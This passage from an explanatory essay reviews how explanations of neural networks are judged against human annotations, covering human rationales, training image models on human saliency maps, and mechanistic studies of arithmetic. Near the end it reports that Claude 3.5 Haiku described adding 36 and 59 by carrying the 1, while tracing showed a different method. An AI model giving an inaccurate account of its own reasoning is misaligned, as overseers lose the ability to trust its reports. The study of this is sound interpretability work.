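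They also found that both scores could keep changing during training after accuracy had levelled off, by enough to reverse the ranking of two methods with close scores. They conclude that human rationales "may not be simply treated as gold standard" and ask for the same caution with the deletion scores. Small differences deserve much less trust, but a result like the one in the *Moonbase* table is still hard to dismiss, because one set of words changes the model's answer eight times as much as another set of the same size.

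### What the instructions do to the answer key

Human rationales also depend on how researchers ask for them. In *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, Chiang and Lee (2022) took 100 short film reviews and 100 common-sense questions, told crowdworkers the correct answers, and had three workers highlight the important words in each text. The researchers varied who did the work and what the instructions said.

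The quality of the highlights depended a lot on the choice of workers. Among workers with an approval rate above 80% on the crowdworking platform, about 17% of submissions for the common-sense questions had no highlights at all, although the instructions said that Chiang and Lee would reject such work. Among workers with a rate above 95%, only about 1.7% of submissions had none, but even these workers, and some with the platform's top qualification, sometimes marked only the first word of a text or picked words at random. Chiang and Lee had to select reliable workers by hand before they could study the instructions.

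Rewording vague instructions made no consistent difference, whether workers looked for "words" or "parts", or for text that "supports" the answer or is "critical for predicting" it. With the plainest wording, they highlighted 36% of the words in a film review on average. Examples had a clear effect. Workers whose sample annotations marked whole phrases highlighted more text, including more filler words such as "the", than workers whose samples marked only the key words. Workers produced the shortest highlights when asked to mark a word if removing it would make them less confident of the answer. This is a deletion test done in the head, and it measures the reader's confidence rather than the model's.

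The same explanation can score differently against a different answer key. If the annotators of the *Moonbase* review had marked the whole phrase "dull, slow and lifeless", an explanation with only the three adjectives would miss "and". Its recall would drop to 3/4 and its F1 from 1.00 to 0.86. Chiang and Lee found that some explanation methods scored better against highlights that annotators made under particular instructions. They also point out that ERASER gives little detail about how most of its annotators were chosen and instructed, so a reader can't tell which methods its answer keys favour.

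### Highlights that language models choose themselves

Users can now get highlights from a language model by asking it to classify a text and then list the words that led to its answer. These lists tend to look sensible, as one would expect from models trained on so much human writing.

Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *Comparing zero-shot self-explanations with human rationales in multilingual text classification*, tested how sensible models' highlights are as explanations of their own answers. The revised version of the study used models from the Gemma3, Llama3, Qwen3 and Mistral families on three tasks: judging the sentiment of sentences from film reviews, detecting forced labour and assessing claims about the climate. Agreement between the models' highlights and people's was moderate on most of the English film review sentences, with a kappa of 0.4 to 0.6. Kappa ranged from 0.12 to 0.48 for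 forced labour and from 0.12 to 0.24 for the climate claims. Sentiment often depends on a few obvious words, and there is more room to disagree about what makes a climate claim believable.

Brandl and Eberle then masked the highlighted words to see whether the models' answers changed. The models' own highlights predicted changes at least as well as human rationales did. The researchers also tried attribution methods, which calculate each word's influence from inside the network. These methods often picked out formatting tokens, the markers that structure the prompt. No annotator would highlight such a marker, so including it can only lower the agreement score, even if the model depends on it.

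Matching human rationales is a low standard, given what Carton and colleagues found. Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models*, tested three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers set in training). The models' explanations of their own answers could correlate with human judgement but did not "fully and accurately follow the model's decision process". *Mind the Gap* (2025) extended the work to models with up to 70 billion parameters and a third task, and found the same gap. If a model lists the words a sensible reader would choose, its explanation will often be accurate, because those words do affect its answer. The explanation is likely to be wrong in cases like *Moonbase*, where the influential word is one that a sensible reader would pass over.

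### Highlights that improve decisions without explaining them

Testing only whether highlights help people, instead of using either family of scores, can reward highlights that don't explain the model's decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Suppose the model correctly classifies 80 of 100 film reviews as positive or negative. A reader who accepts its answer when words are highlighted and reverses it when punctuation is highlighted will get all 100 right. The reader gains 20 correct answers without learning why the model called any review negative.

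Real systems can't detect exactly when they are wrong, but Jacovi and Goldberg note that any correlation between how good the highlights look and how often the model is right will improve users' decisions. A deletion test would expose the imagined system, because deleting its randomly highlighted words should affect the model's output no more than the random baseline does.

### Evidence that is useful in itself

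Scoring against human highlights is easier to justify for some tasks. In *Diagnostics-Guided Explanation Generation*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2021) argue that in fact-checking and question answering, human rationales mark the passages that contain the information needed for the answer. Finding those passages is therefore part of the task. If a system says that a claim is false and highlights the sentence that refutes it, the user can read the sentence and check. The highlight is useful even if the model never used it. FEVER's official score follows this principle, giving credit for a verdict only when the system also finds the evidence.

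This seems right, and it makes agreement with annotators a fair measure of how well a system finds evidence, but it doesn't mean the highlights explain how the system reached its verdict. Atanasova and colleagues' own model picked out the evidence in FEVER with an F1 of 93.9 out of 100. When they removed the sentences it had selected, it still gave the same verdict 85.1% of the time, partly because many of the texts contain the evidence more than once. But even when given only the claim, the model scored 75.6 on the verdicts, compared with 89.3 when it also had the text. Much of its success apparently came from the way false claims tend to be worded. Checking the highlighted sentence protects a user from a wrong verdict on that claim, but it doesn't show a developer how the model will handle claims worded differently.

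In *QUACKIE*, Rychener, Renard and colleagues (2020) tried to build an answer key that also serves the developer. They gave models a question and a passage and asked only whether the passage contains the answer. The key is the sentence containing the answer, since removing it would change the correct response, so no annotator has to judge what looks important. In deletion tests, removing that sentence lowered the models' confidence much more than removing everything else. They still had to leave out the models' mistakes, because the task supplies no key for them. The approach also needs a task whose definition determines which sentence holds the evidence, so it does not work for film reviews, which have no such sentence.

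## Training image models to look where people look

The strongest defence of human annotations is that they can be right about what a model should do even when they are wrong about what it did. Someone who draws a box around a husky may be requiring the network to recognise the dog from the dog itself. If a faithful heat map then highlights the snow, the network does not meet that requirement, and the mismatch exposes a shortcut. Annotations then serve to find faults in models, and perhaps to correct them, rather than to grade explanations.

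*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) distinguishes the features that ought to determine the label from those that influence the model's prediction, "even if the model relies on spurious or undesirable correlations". People can often identify the features that ought to matter, but finding out whether the model uses different ones requires an explanation method already known to be faithful.

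*Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) recalls a model trained on hospital records, which learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to return to hospital. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but hospitals had given these patients better care. More records from the same hospitals would have confirmed the pattern, but a doctor who saw asthma listed as a reason for low risk would have objected.

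### Penalising the wrong reasons

Ross and colleagues made this kind of knowledge part of a network's training. Training adjusts a network to reduce a number called the loss, and theirs has three terms:

loss = right answers + λ₁ × right reasons + λ₂ × regular

The "right answers" term is the usual penalty for giving the correct category a low probability. For the "right reasons" term, people mark the pixels that should not matter, and the program adds up the squared gradients (the output's sensitivity) at those pixels. The "regular" term discourages large weights, a standard way to keep the model from memorising the training data. The two λs set how much the second and third terms count.

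To test the method, they added a small grey square to a corner of each picture in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. In the training pictures, the shade depended on the digit, so every 7 had the same shade. In the test pictures, the shade was random. A network trained and tested without the squares scored 96% on the test pictures. When trained with the squares, it scored 99.6% on the training pictures but only 55% on the test pictures. When they penalised sensitivity to the squares during training, test accuracy returned to the level of the network trained without them.

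The penalty only discourages a network from using pixels marked as irrelevant. Ross and colleagues decided against also rewarding sensitivity to relevant pixels, because even a relevant pixel may have little effect when the network is already confident, and nobody knows in advance how large the effect should be. A network penalised for using a grey square can therefore still use anything else in the picture, including cues that experts haven't thought of or can't see, whereas one trained to match a box is penalised for using any such cues outside it.

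They also found a way to start without annotations. They trained a network, marked the pixels it was most sensitive to, trained a second network with a penalty for sensitivity to those pixels, and repeated the process. This produces a set of networks that are accurate for different reasons, and an expert can choose among them. On the digits with grey squares, one repetition was enough to recover the original accuracy. People still decide the outcome, but they do it by judging the reasons the networks use instead of listing acceptable ones beforehand.

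### Coloured patches in skin photographs

A widely used set of skin photographs from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration contains an unintended shortcut. About half of the images of benign lesions include a colourful patch, and none of the images of cancerous ones do. A network can learn that a patch means "benign", which doesn't help it judge the skin of a patient without one.

Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, penalised the network for using this shortcut. They wrote a program to find the patches by their colour, and used an explanation method that estimates the contribution of a whole group of pixels. Ross and colleagues had used the gradient for each pixel. On test images without patches, the penalty raised the network's AUC from 0.87 to 0.89 and its F1 from 0.56 to 0.61. The simpler approach of leaving the patch images out of training achieved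 much of this gain, with scores of 0.88 and 0.59. The penalty from Ross and colleagues did much worse, at 0.75 and 0.46, although memory limits prevented Rieger and colleagues from tuning it properly.

Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, repeated the experiment with a smaller network and reported percentage accuracy for each group of patients. The last row combines the gradient penalty with their own method.

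| Training | Benign, no patch | Benign, patch | Cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55.9 | 96.5 | 79.6 |
| Penalty from Ross and colleagues | 67.1 | 99.0 | 63.2 |
| Penalty from Rieger and colleagues | 72.1 | 98.9 | 62.2 |
| Combined method | 69.6 | 98.8 | 70.4 |

Both penalties improved results for patients with benign lesions and no patch, but the networks trained with them missed more cancers. The ordinary network had tended to call any lesion without a patch cancerous, so it caught many cancers just because they had no patch. Removing a shortcut can therefore be right and still make a model worse at what matters most to its users, at least until the model learns a better way to classify.

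Heo and colleagues also explain why a penalty on heat maps may not remove a shortcut. A gradient covers only tiny changes to one picture, so a network's output can be flat around every training picture and still change a great deal between them. They therefore changed the irrelevant pixels during training, choosing the changes that most increased the network's error, and trained it to keep giving the right answer. This is close to running a deletion test at every step of training. On photographs of plant leaves, where networks had learned to use the background, they replaced the background with a uniform colour and measured accuracy on the worse of the two classes. Ordinary training scored 54.8%, the gradient penalty 68.2% and their method 78.5%.

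### The ClickMe game and 84 networks

These experiments all started from a known shortcut. A more ambitious approach trains networks to use the evidence people use, whether or not anyone suspects a fault. *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) began by measuring how far networks already do this.

Their human data came mainly from ClickMe, an online game. A player sees a photograph and selects the parts that seem most useful for recognising the object. Those parts appear on a blank canvas, and a neural network partner tries to name the object as quickly as possible. Averaging the selections across players produces a map of how likely each pixel is to be selected. ClickMe has maps for 196,499 photographs from ImageNet, the large labelled collection also used to train the networks. Players favoured the faces of animals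 and the working parts of tools, such as the blade of a shovel. The maps are more specific than boxes around objects because they record which parts people find useful.

Fel and colleagues made the networks' maps with the plain gradient method. They ranked the pixels of each photograph by importance in the human map and in the network's map, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. They also split the players at random into two halves, whose maps had an average correlation of 0.66. They divided each network's correlation by this number, so a network with a raw correlation of 0.25 scores 0.25 / 0.66, or 38%. A score of 100% means that the network agrees with people as well as people agree with each other.

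The best of the 84 networks, DenseNet121, scored only 38% for agreement. Among networks more accurate than DenseNet121, agreement tended to fall as accuracy rose. The most accurate, a version of ConvNeXt, named 85.8% of ImageNet's test photographs correctly and scored 22% for agreement, the same as BagNet33, whose accuracy was only 63%. As with the pointing game, a baseline that ignores the picture did surprisingly well. The average of all the ClickMe maps, a blob near the middle, matched individual human maps better than half of the networks did.

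The downward trend remained when Fel and colleagues shrank the maps by a factor of 4 or 16, so noisy maps alone do not explain it. It also appeared with Clicktionary, a smaller game in which both players are people. Fel and colleagues suggest that the newest networks may have found better strategies than people's, but consider it equally likely that part of the improvement comes from shortcuts in ImageNet.

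### The trend since 2022

*Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) extended the comparison to hundreds of networks. About 30% of them matched human accuracy on a version of ImageNet that allows several correct labels per photograph. A network trained to resist images altered to fool it had the highest agreement with the ClickMe maps, at about 50%, and agreement dropped steeply among more accurate networks. Networks also got better at predicting the recorded responses of neurons in an object-recognition area of monkeys' brains until they reached around 70% accuracy on ImageNet, and then got worse.

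Linsley and colleagues attribute the drop to features such as background textures and watermarks, some of which are clearly shortcuts. But they also expect unfamiliar strategies to be valuable in tasks such as analysing biomedical images, for which evolution did not prepare human vision. A falling score is a good reason to examine a network, but it doesn't show whether the network has learned a shortcut or a useful unfamiliar strategy.

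Recent studies compare the maps of newer models that handle both images and text with where people's eyes rest, rather than where people choose to click. *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that the maps of one such model, Molmo 7B-D, matched human gaze about as well as the best model built for the study, while those of Qwen3.5 9B matched it much less well. A baseline that recorded only where people generally look, mostly the centre, also predicted gaze well. Molmo's maps were the most edge-like of any model's, so part of its score may come from outlines, which attract people's eyes whatever they are trying to do.

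*Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested for a less superficial match by varying the goal. Maps from Qwen and Gemma models were more like human gaze maps when the model and the people had the same goal, although the models had not learned from eye-tracking data. If a picture contains the object people are searching for, a match could come merely from finding it. The paper therefore treats pictures without the object as more revealing, because a match there has to come from knowing where such objects usually are. General training evidently gives these models some human-like habits, so the trend on ImageNet doesn't show that more capable models will always look at pictures less as people do.

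### Training on the human maps

In a doctoral thesis, Fel (2024), in *Sparks of Explainability*, describes what prompted the next step. In tests with real users, heat maps helped people spot biases in simple cases but were of little use in complex ones. One possible reason was that the networks' strategies were too unlike ours for a map to make sense of them. Fel and colleagues therefore trained networks on the ClickMe maps with a method they called the neural harmonizer. In simplified notation, its loss is:

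loss = λ₁ × Σ ‖z(Pᵢ(network's map))⁺ − z(Pᵢ(human map))⁺‖ + classification error + λ₂ × Σ θ²

The first term measures how far the network's gradient map is from the human map, and each symbol in it deals with a practical problem:

- Pᵢ blurs and shrinks both maps to a series of coarser sizes, and the sum Σ adds up the differences at every size. Players' clicks are not accurate to the pixel, so a network gets credit for finding the right area.
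- z rescales each map to have an average of 0 and a standard spread of 1. Gradients may be tiny numbers and click probabilities are not, and this makes the comparison depend on the pattern alone.
- The ⁺ sets everything below average to zero, so that only the most important areas count.

The classification error is the same as the "right answers" term in Ross and colleagues' loss, and the final term again keeps the weights (θ) small. Photographs without a ClickMe map contribute only to these two terms.

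Fel and colleagues trained four kinds of network this way and tested them on photographs not used in training. The largest change was in a vision transformer (ViT), which processes an image as a grid of patches. Its agreement with people rose from 28.7% to 72.6%, and its accuracy on ImageNet improved by 4%. VGG16 and ResNet50 also improved on both measures, while EfficientNetB0 gained a lot of agreement but very little accuracy.

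These results count against any claim that making a network more human-like always makes it perform worse. The trade-off appeared across the 84 networks that developers had already built, but training could make a network both more human-like and more accurate. The ClickMe maps gave the networks information that labels alone don't contain, which may be why accuracy rose. But according to earlier work that *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) reviews, training networks to share people's judgements of similarity helps them retrieve related images but may make them worse at classification.

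Agreement can also rise without human maps in the training. In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) trained versions of one network design on the same data, changing only the balance between two goals: naming the object and learning which images are likely to occur. A mixture of the two gave the highest agreement with the ClickMe maps and on five other comparisons with human vision. Because nothing else changed, the differences in agreement came from the training goal.

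### A different model or a different map

The 72.6% figure comes from the same kind of map that the loss had trained the network to make more like the human one. A network could reach that figure by using the evidence people use, or by changing its gradients while its decisions still depended on largely the same things as before. The same doubt applies to language models that are rewarded for readable text.

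Baniecki, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2023), in *Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth*, showed that training can easily change where a model's explanation maps fall. They took a network that detects diseases in chest X-rays and trained it further on images in which radiologists had outlined the relevant region. One copy learned to produce Grad-CAM maps inside the outlines, and another learned to produce them outside. The hit rate is the pointing-game score, which ranges from 0 to 1.

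| Condition | Version | AUC | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged cardiomediastinum (widening of the area around the heart) | Original | 0.83 | 0.36 |
| | Trained towards the outlines | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| | Trained away from them | 0.87 | 0.00 |
| Atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung) | Original | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| | Trained towards the outlines | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| | Trained away from them | 0.83 | 0.03 |

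For the first condition, one network's heat maps agreed with the radiologists nearly every time and the other's never did, yet both networks were equally good at the diagnosis. The second network may have found equally good evidence elsewhere in the X-ray, or the extra training may have mostly changed the maps. Equal AUCs don't show which. Either way, a hospital that preferred the first network for its heat maps would gain no accuracy on such images.

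The effect was weaker in the wider experiments of Baniecki and colleagues, which combined three network designs with four other explanation methods. Some maps barely changed, and in several cases the two versions differed in accuracy. But in one combination the share of heat inside the outline differed by 17 percentage points on average, although both versions had an AUC of 0.72.

Fel and colleagues have better evidence that their training changed the network, because they also tested its decisions. They showed 199 people photographs in which between 1% and 100% of the object was visible against scrambled noise, starting with the parts that Clicktionary players had found most useful. People had 550 milliseconds to decide whether the picture contained an animal. The networks did the same task, and the researchers compared how quickly accuracy rose as more of the object became visible.

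The ordinary ViT needed to see more of the object than people did. The harmonised one followed the human curve much more closely, although its training hadn't required this. If training had only rearranged the network's gradients, we wouldn't expect it to get better at recognising animals from the parts people choose. Linsley and colleagues also report that harmonised networks better predict the responses of monkeys' neurons. The test with hidden parts shows that the network can use the parts people choose, but because the noise removes the background, the test can't show whether the network still relies on the background when there is one.

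Fel and colleagues also made maps from the ViT's attention weights, and these results are harder to interpret. The maps' correlation with the human maps was almost the same with harmonised training (0.38) as without it (0.393). They conclude that the training changed how the network combines information but not its attention, which fits the results on hidden parts. A reader who relied on attention maps would therefore have seen no sign of a change that was very large in the gradient maps.

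*Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (Viviano, Simpson and colleagues, 2019) uses chest X-rays for a stricter test, performance under new conditions. In the first task, detecting an enlarged heart, 90% of the sick patients in the training data came from one hospital's collection, while 90% of those in the test data came from another's. The second task, detecting pneumonia, made the same switch with the direction from which the X-ray was taken. A network that used the hospital or the direction to identify sick patients would do badly on the test. The table compares ordinary training with four methods that discourage the network from relying on parts of the image outside a mask. Overlap is the intersection over union of the gradient map and the mask.

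| Training | Heart, AUC | Heart, overlap | Pneumonia, AUC | Pneumonia, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Scramble everything outside the mask | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| Penalise internal changes when the outside is scrambled | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Penalise gradients outside the mask (GradMask) | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Penalty from Ross and colleagues | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

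The ordinary pneumonia network's AUC of 0.20 is far worse than guessing, so the shortcut was leading it to wrong predictions. The method that helped most raised the AUC to 0.68, although its maps were slightly further from the radiologists' boxes than the ordinary network's. GradMask's maps were closest to the boxes, but its network did no better than guessing. On the heart task, the best AUC also came without better maps.

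The masks still helped somewhat, since three of the four methods improved the AUC on the heart task. But Viviano and colleagues could not tell from the maps which networks had improved. One reason may be that a shortcut can extend across the whole image, as when differences between two scanners affect every pixel, including those inside the mask. The training also reduced performance when there was no shortcut to remove. On pneumonia data in which the direction of the X-ray carried no information, the most helpful method lowered the AUC from 0.76 to 0.60. The datasets were small and the shifts severe, so results may differ in milder cases.

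### Reporting agreement as a property of the model

If human annotations describe what a model should use, a report on the model should include its agreement with them alongside its accuracy. Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan propose this in *Explanation Alignment*, a paper from MIT. They apply one heat map method to every test image and average the pointing game result or the overlap with the human annotation.

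They tested the idea on digits with a coloured square in the corner. One network learned from pictures in which the colour indicated the digit, and the other from pictures in which the colour was random. Both were over 98% accurate on test pictures where the colour indicated the digit. But the hottest point fell on the digit in 69.9% of pictures for the second network and in only 4.8% for the first. When the colours became random, the first network's accuracy dropped to 46.1%. Its low agreement score was an early sign of this problem, and nobody had to guess that colour was the cause to see it.

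They found the same with photographs of faces. In their training data, people with black hair were usually smiling and people with blond hair usually weren't. A network trained on these photographs detected smiles with 93.6% accuracy on test data with a similar pattern, but the hottest point on its maps was never on the mouth. Its accuracy was below 50% for people who didn't fit the pattern.

A model can score low without being faulty. In another experiment, Bang and colleagues trained three copies of a smile detector on balanced data, and all three were 92% to 93% accurate. The hottest point was on the mouth in 84% of pictures for the first copy and in 0.2% for the second, which mostly used the nose. The third used both. Compared with an annotation of the mouth alone, the second copy would look as bad as the model that relied on hair. But a smile changes the whole face, and this copy might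 work better on people whose mouths are covered. The researchers suggest comparing each model with several acceptable annotations.

They also scored 195 ImageNet networks. Overlap ranged from 0 to 0.2 with plain gradients and from 0.1 to 0.6 with Grad-CAM, so a score means little unless the method is named. Gradient maps of transformers tend to be blocky, which makes their scores hard to compare with those of older designs. This is also a reason for caution about the ClickMe trend, whose newer networks include transformers. Agreement also did not predict how well a network would adapt to a different set of images after seeing one example of each category.

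Some networks had high agreement but low accuracy. Bang and colleagues suspect that these networks used shortcuts inside the object, which no comparison of regions can detect. For example, if every apple in the training data is red, a network can learn to recognise apples by their colour alone. Its heat maps will always fall on the apple, but it may fail to recognise a green one.

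## Arithmetic done in an unfamiliar way and described in a familiar one

When an image network's heat map highlights different parts of an image than people would, it is often unclear whether the network has learned a shortcut or a good method that people don't use. There is much less doubt with addition, because everyone agrees that 36 + 59 is 95 and anyone can write thousands of new sums to see whether a method keeps working. Researchers can therefore check whether a model is right separately from whether it reasons as people do.

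### Adding by turning a dial

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, to do modular addition, or clock arithmetic, in which the numbers start again from 0 after reaching a limit. Their version had 113 numbers, from 0 to 112, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The network received each number as a separate symbol without digits, so nothing in the input showed that 57 comes after 56. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. At first it only memorised them, but after about 10,000 passes through the data its accuracy on pairs it had never seen rose to nearly 100%.

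A person would add the two numbers and subtract 113 if the result was 113 or more. The network learned to treat each number as a rotation instead. On a 12-hour clock, each hour is a turn of 30°, so 9 is 270° and 5 is 150°, which add up to 420°. This is 60° past a full circle of 360°, so the hand points to 2 without a separate step to subtract 12.

The network has no dial to turn, so it represents each rotation by its sine and cosine. For inputs a and b, and an angle w that sets the size of one step, it uses two trigonometric identities:

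cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

On the clock, w is 30°. The cosine and sine of 270° are 0 and −1, and those of 150° are −0.87 and 0.5. The first line therefore gives 0.5 and the second 0.87, which are the cosine and sine of 60°. The network then scores every possible answer c:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

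The score is highest, at 1, when c is the right answer, but the neighbouring answers, 1 and 3, score almost as high, at 0.87. The network widens the gap by using several step sizes at once and adding up the scores. Suppose the clock had a second dial, on which each hour was a turn of 150°. The answer 2 would score 1 on both dials, for a total of 2. The answer 3 would score 0.87 on the first and −0.87 on the second, for a total of 0, and no wrong answer would total more than 1. The main network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five step sizes.

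The researchers established this from the network's weights and internal activity. Both rise and fall in regular waves, mostly at the same five frequencies. Of the 512 neurons (basic computing units) in the main processing layer, 433 closely followed a formula that used only one of those frequencies. When the researchers replaced these neurons with the formulas, accuracy didn't change. Removing the five frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing the other 95% of frequencies slightly improved it. The replacement experiment goes further than a deletion test because it shows that the formulas can do the job of the neurons they describe.

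Few explanations of a neural network are this complete, and this one took a lot of manual work on a tiny network with a single task. Rotation also isn't the only solution. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier work in which different training settings led to different mechanisms for the same sums. But the method does appear in more than one design. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometric identities in a model that does modular addition with images.

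### Two paths to 95

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model Anthropic released in October 2024, adds 36 and 59.

They found two paths running in parallel. One roughly estimates the sum, combining "near 36" with "near 60" to get "near 92". The other finds the last digit, as if from a memorised table in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a sum ending in 5. Together the paths produce 95. Neither needs to carry a 1, because the rough estimate settles the tens digit. If the estimate puts the sum anywhere from 88 to 97, for example, 95 is the only candidate that ends in 5.

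A single neuron often takes part in many unrelated tasks, so to find the paths, Lindsey and colleagues trained a more readable replacement for parts of the model, made of 30 million "features" that often respond to one recognisable thing each. They ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 to see which ones activated each feature, and traced how the active features influenced one another and the answer. This gave them a hypothesis about the original model, which they tested by changing features in the original and watching its output.

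One of these tests used an academic citation, where the feature for 6 and 9 was also active. The journal's volume number was 36, and the year before its founding was 1959, so the correct year was 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers swapped in the feature for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998, as expected if the feature supplies the last digit. The feature for 6 and 9 was also active in a table of astronomical observation times and in a column of rising costs.

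Lindsey and colleagues have good evidence that the two paths exist and affect the answer, but the paths may not be the whole mechanism. Their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published cases from those successes. The replacement model is also an imperfect copy of the original, and they grouped its features by hand.

The researchers also asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones to make 15, "carried the 1", and added the tens. The researchers traced how it computed the answer in that conversation too, and found the same features as before, with no sign of the method it described. They point out that a model learns to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, but learns to do them through whatever weight changes improve its predictions. Training therefore doesn't ensure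 that the model's explanation matches its method.

*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) generalizes this point. A model produces a self-explanation through a further computation that starts with the answer already given and may not involve the process that produced it. Reading more transcripts can't show whether it does, because a transcript that leaves out a cause doesn't show whether the model used it.

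### Scoring the two descriptions

Suppose researchers grade the model's account of 36 + 59 against a schoolbook answer key with three steps: add the ones to get 15, carry the 1, and add the tens with the carried 1 to get 9. The model could instead have said, accurately, that it estimated the sum at about 92, worked out separately that the last digit must be 5, and combined the two. The table shows how both accounts score, first against the schoolbook key and then against the three steps that Lindsey and colleagues traced.

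| | "I carried the 1" | "About 92, ending in 5" |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the schoolbook steps | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Matches the traced steps | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

This scoring is lenient towards both accounts, since it counts "6 + 9 = 15" and "a 6 and a 9 make a sum ending in 5" as the same step. Even so, the inaccurate account gets full marks when scored against the schoolbook key, and the accurate one fails. Both accounts end in 95, so checking the answer doesn't show which one is accurate.

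The model's reply is a valid argument that 95 is correct, and a child learning to add would get more from it than from an accurate account of how Haiku got the answer. But the reply gives a poor idea of how the model is likely to go wrong. A pupil who forgets to carry writes 85, whereas a fault in Haiku's last-digit path would tend to produce a number of about the right size with the wrong last digit, such as 98.

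*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) examines whether training could teach models to describe their internal mechanisms faithfully. The explanations used for such training would have to be based on the model's internal computations, because textbook explanations of arithmetic would only reinforce the account Haiku already gives.

### Looking for the carried 1

Several studies have looked for the schoolbook method in other language models. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that locate mechanisms inside models, tests for an internal variable that records whether there is a 1 to carry. The researchers transferred this variable from one sum to another to see whether the answer changed as it should. At first they seemed to have found it in the middle layers, but in those examples the carry and the tens digit of the answer always changed together. When they chose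 sums at random to break that link, the test failed completely, so they had probably found the tens digit instead.

*Addition in Four Movements* (2025), by contrast, reports that carries, sums and individual digits become readable in an orderly sequence in the internal activity of LLaMA3-8B-Instruct. This shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it to get the answer. For sums with more digits, *The Shape of Addition* (2026) traces most wrong digits to a faulty internal carry. A digit is one too low when the model loses a carry and one too high when it invents one. Something like carrying may therefore matter in long sums even if it plays no part in 36 + 59.

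Better evidence supports the idea that language models use something like a dial. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, which got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of the 10,000 two-number sums right. All three represented a number by its position on circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100, and by its position along a line. The circle that repeats every 10 gives the last digit, and the line gives the rough size, much like the two paths in Haiku. When the researchers replaced GPT-J's internal representation of a number with this geometric description, the model kept most of its ability to find the right sum. However, they couldn't isolate the step that combines two numbers into one, and they accept that rotation around the circles may be only one of several methods the models use.

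Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B counts months by ordinary addition. Asked which month is six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and only later converts 14 to February. Language models represent the months as points on a circle, so after the discovery of rotation it was natural to suppose that they count months by rotating around it, as Nanda and colleagues' network might.

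They showed this by moving internal activity between prompts. Activity from "6+8=" made the model answer "February" to a question about other months, and activity from the question about August made it answer 14, or sometimes 114, to an unrelated sum. The model used the same 28 neurons for months, weekdays, hours and plain addition. When it got a month wrong, it had often worked out the correct total but failed to convert it to a month. Graders using an answer key from experts in neural networks would have marked the true account wrong if the key described rotation on a 12-month circle.

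### Competence that doesn't look human

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, use the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for the tendency to treat any substantial difference from the human strategy as evidence that a model's solution lacks generality, even when the model does as well as people or better. An example would be concluding that a model can't really add because it gets correct sums by an unfamiliar method.

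They propose asking instead whether the strategy generalises. A network that had learned a general procedure would be competent at addition, however strange the procedure looked to us, whereas a giant table of memorised sums would not, because it couldn't handle a sum that wasn't in the table. Nanda and colleagues' network clearly passes this test. It had never seen 70% of the possible pairs, and it got nearly all of those right.

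Millière and Rathkopf argue that human abilities are a sensible starting point for deciding what to look for in a model, but shouldn't become conditions that it must meet. They are answering the objection that human cognition may be the only proper standard, since humans are the only undisputed example of thinking with language and language models learn from text that humans wrote. Whether a model can add has to remain a question that evidence could settle either way. If "addition" simply meant carrying the 1, no experiment could show that the rotating network adds, and its accuracy on unseen pairs would be irrelevant.

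This answer seems right, and it doesn't require anyone to stop comparing models with people. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, argue more broadly against assuming that human-like methods, or tests designed for humans, are best for language models. They too want to add other approaches while keeping the human-inspired ones, which have led to advances such as prompting models to write out their steps.

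Millière and Rathkopf also warn against the opposite mistake, in which researchers can read a human-like method into a pattern that contributes little to what the network does. The variable in *MIB* that looked like a carry shows how easily this happens.

### A bag of rules

An unfamiliar method can also be a poor one. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) found that four language models, including two that Kantamneni and Tegmark later studied, do arithmetic with many small rules, a "bag of heuristics", rather than a single procedure.

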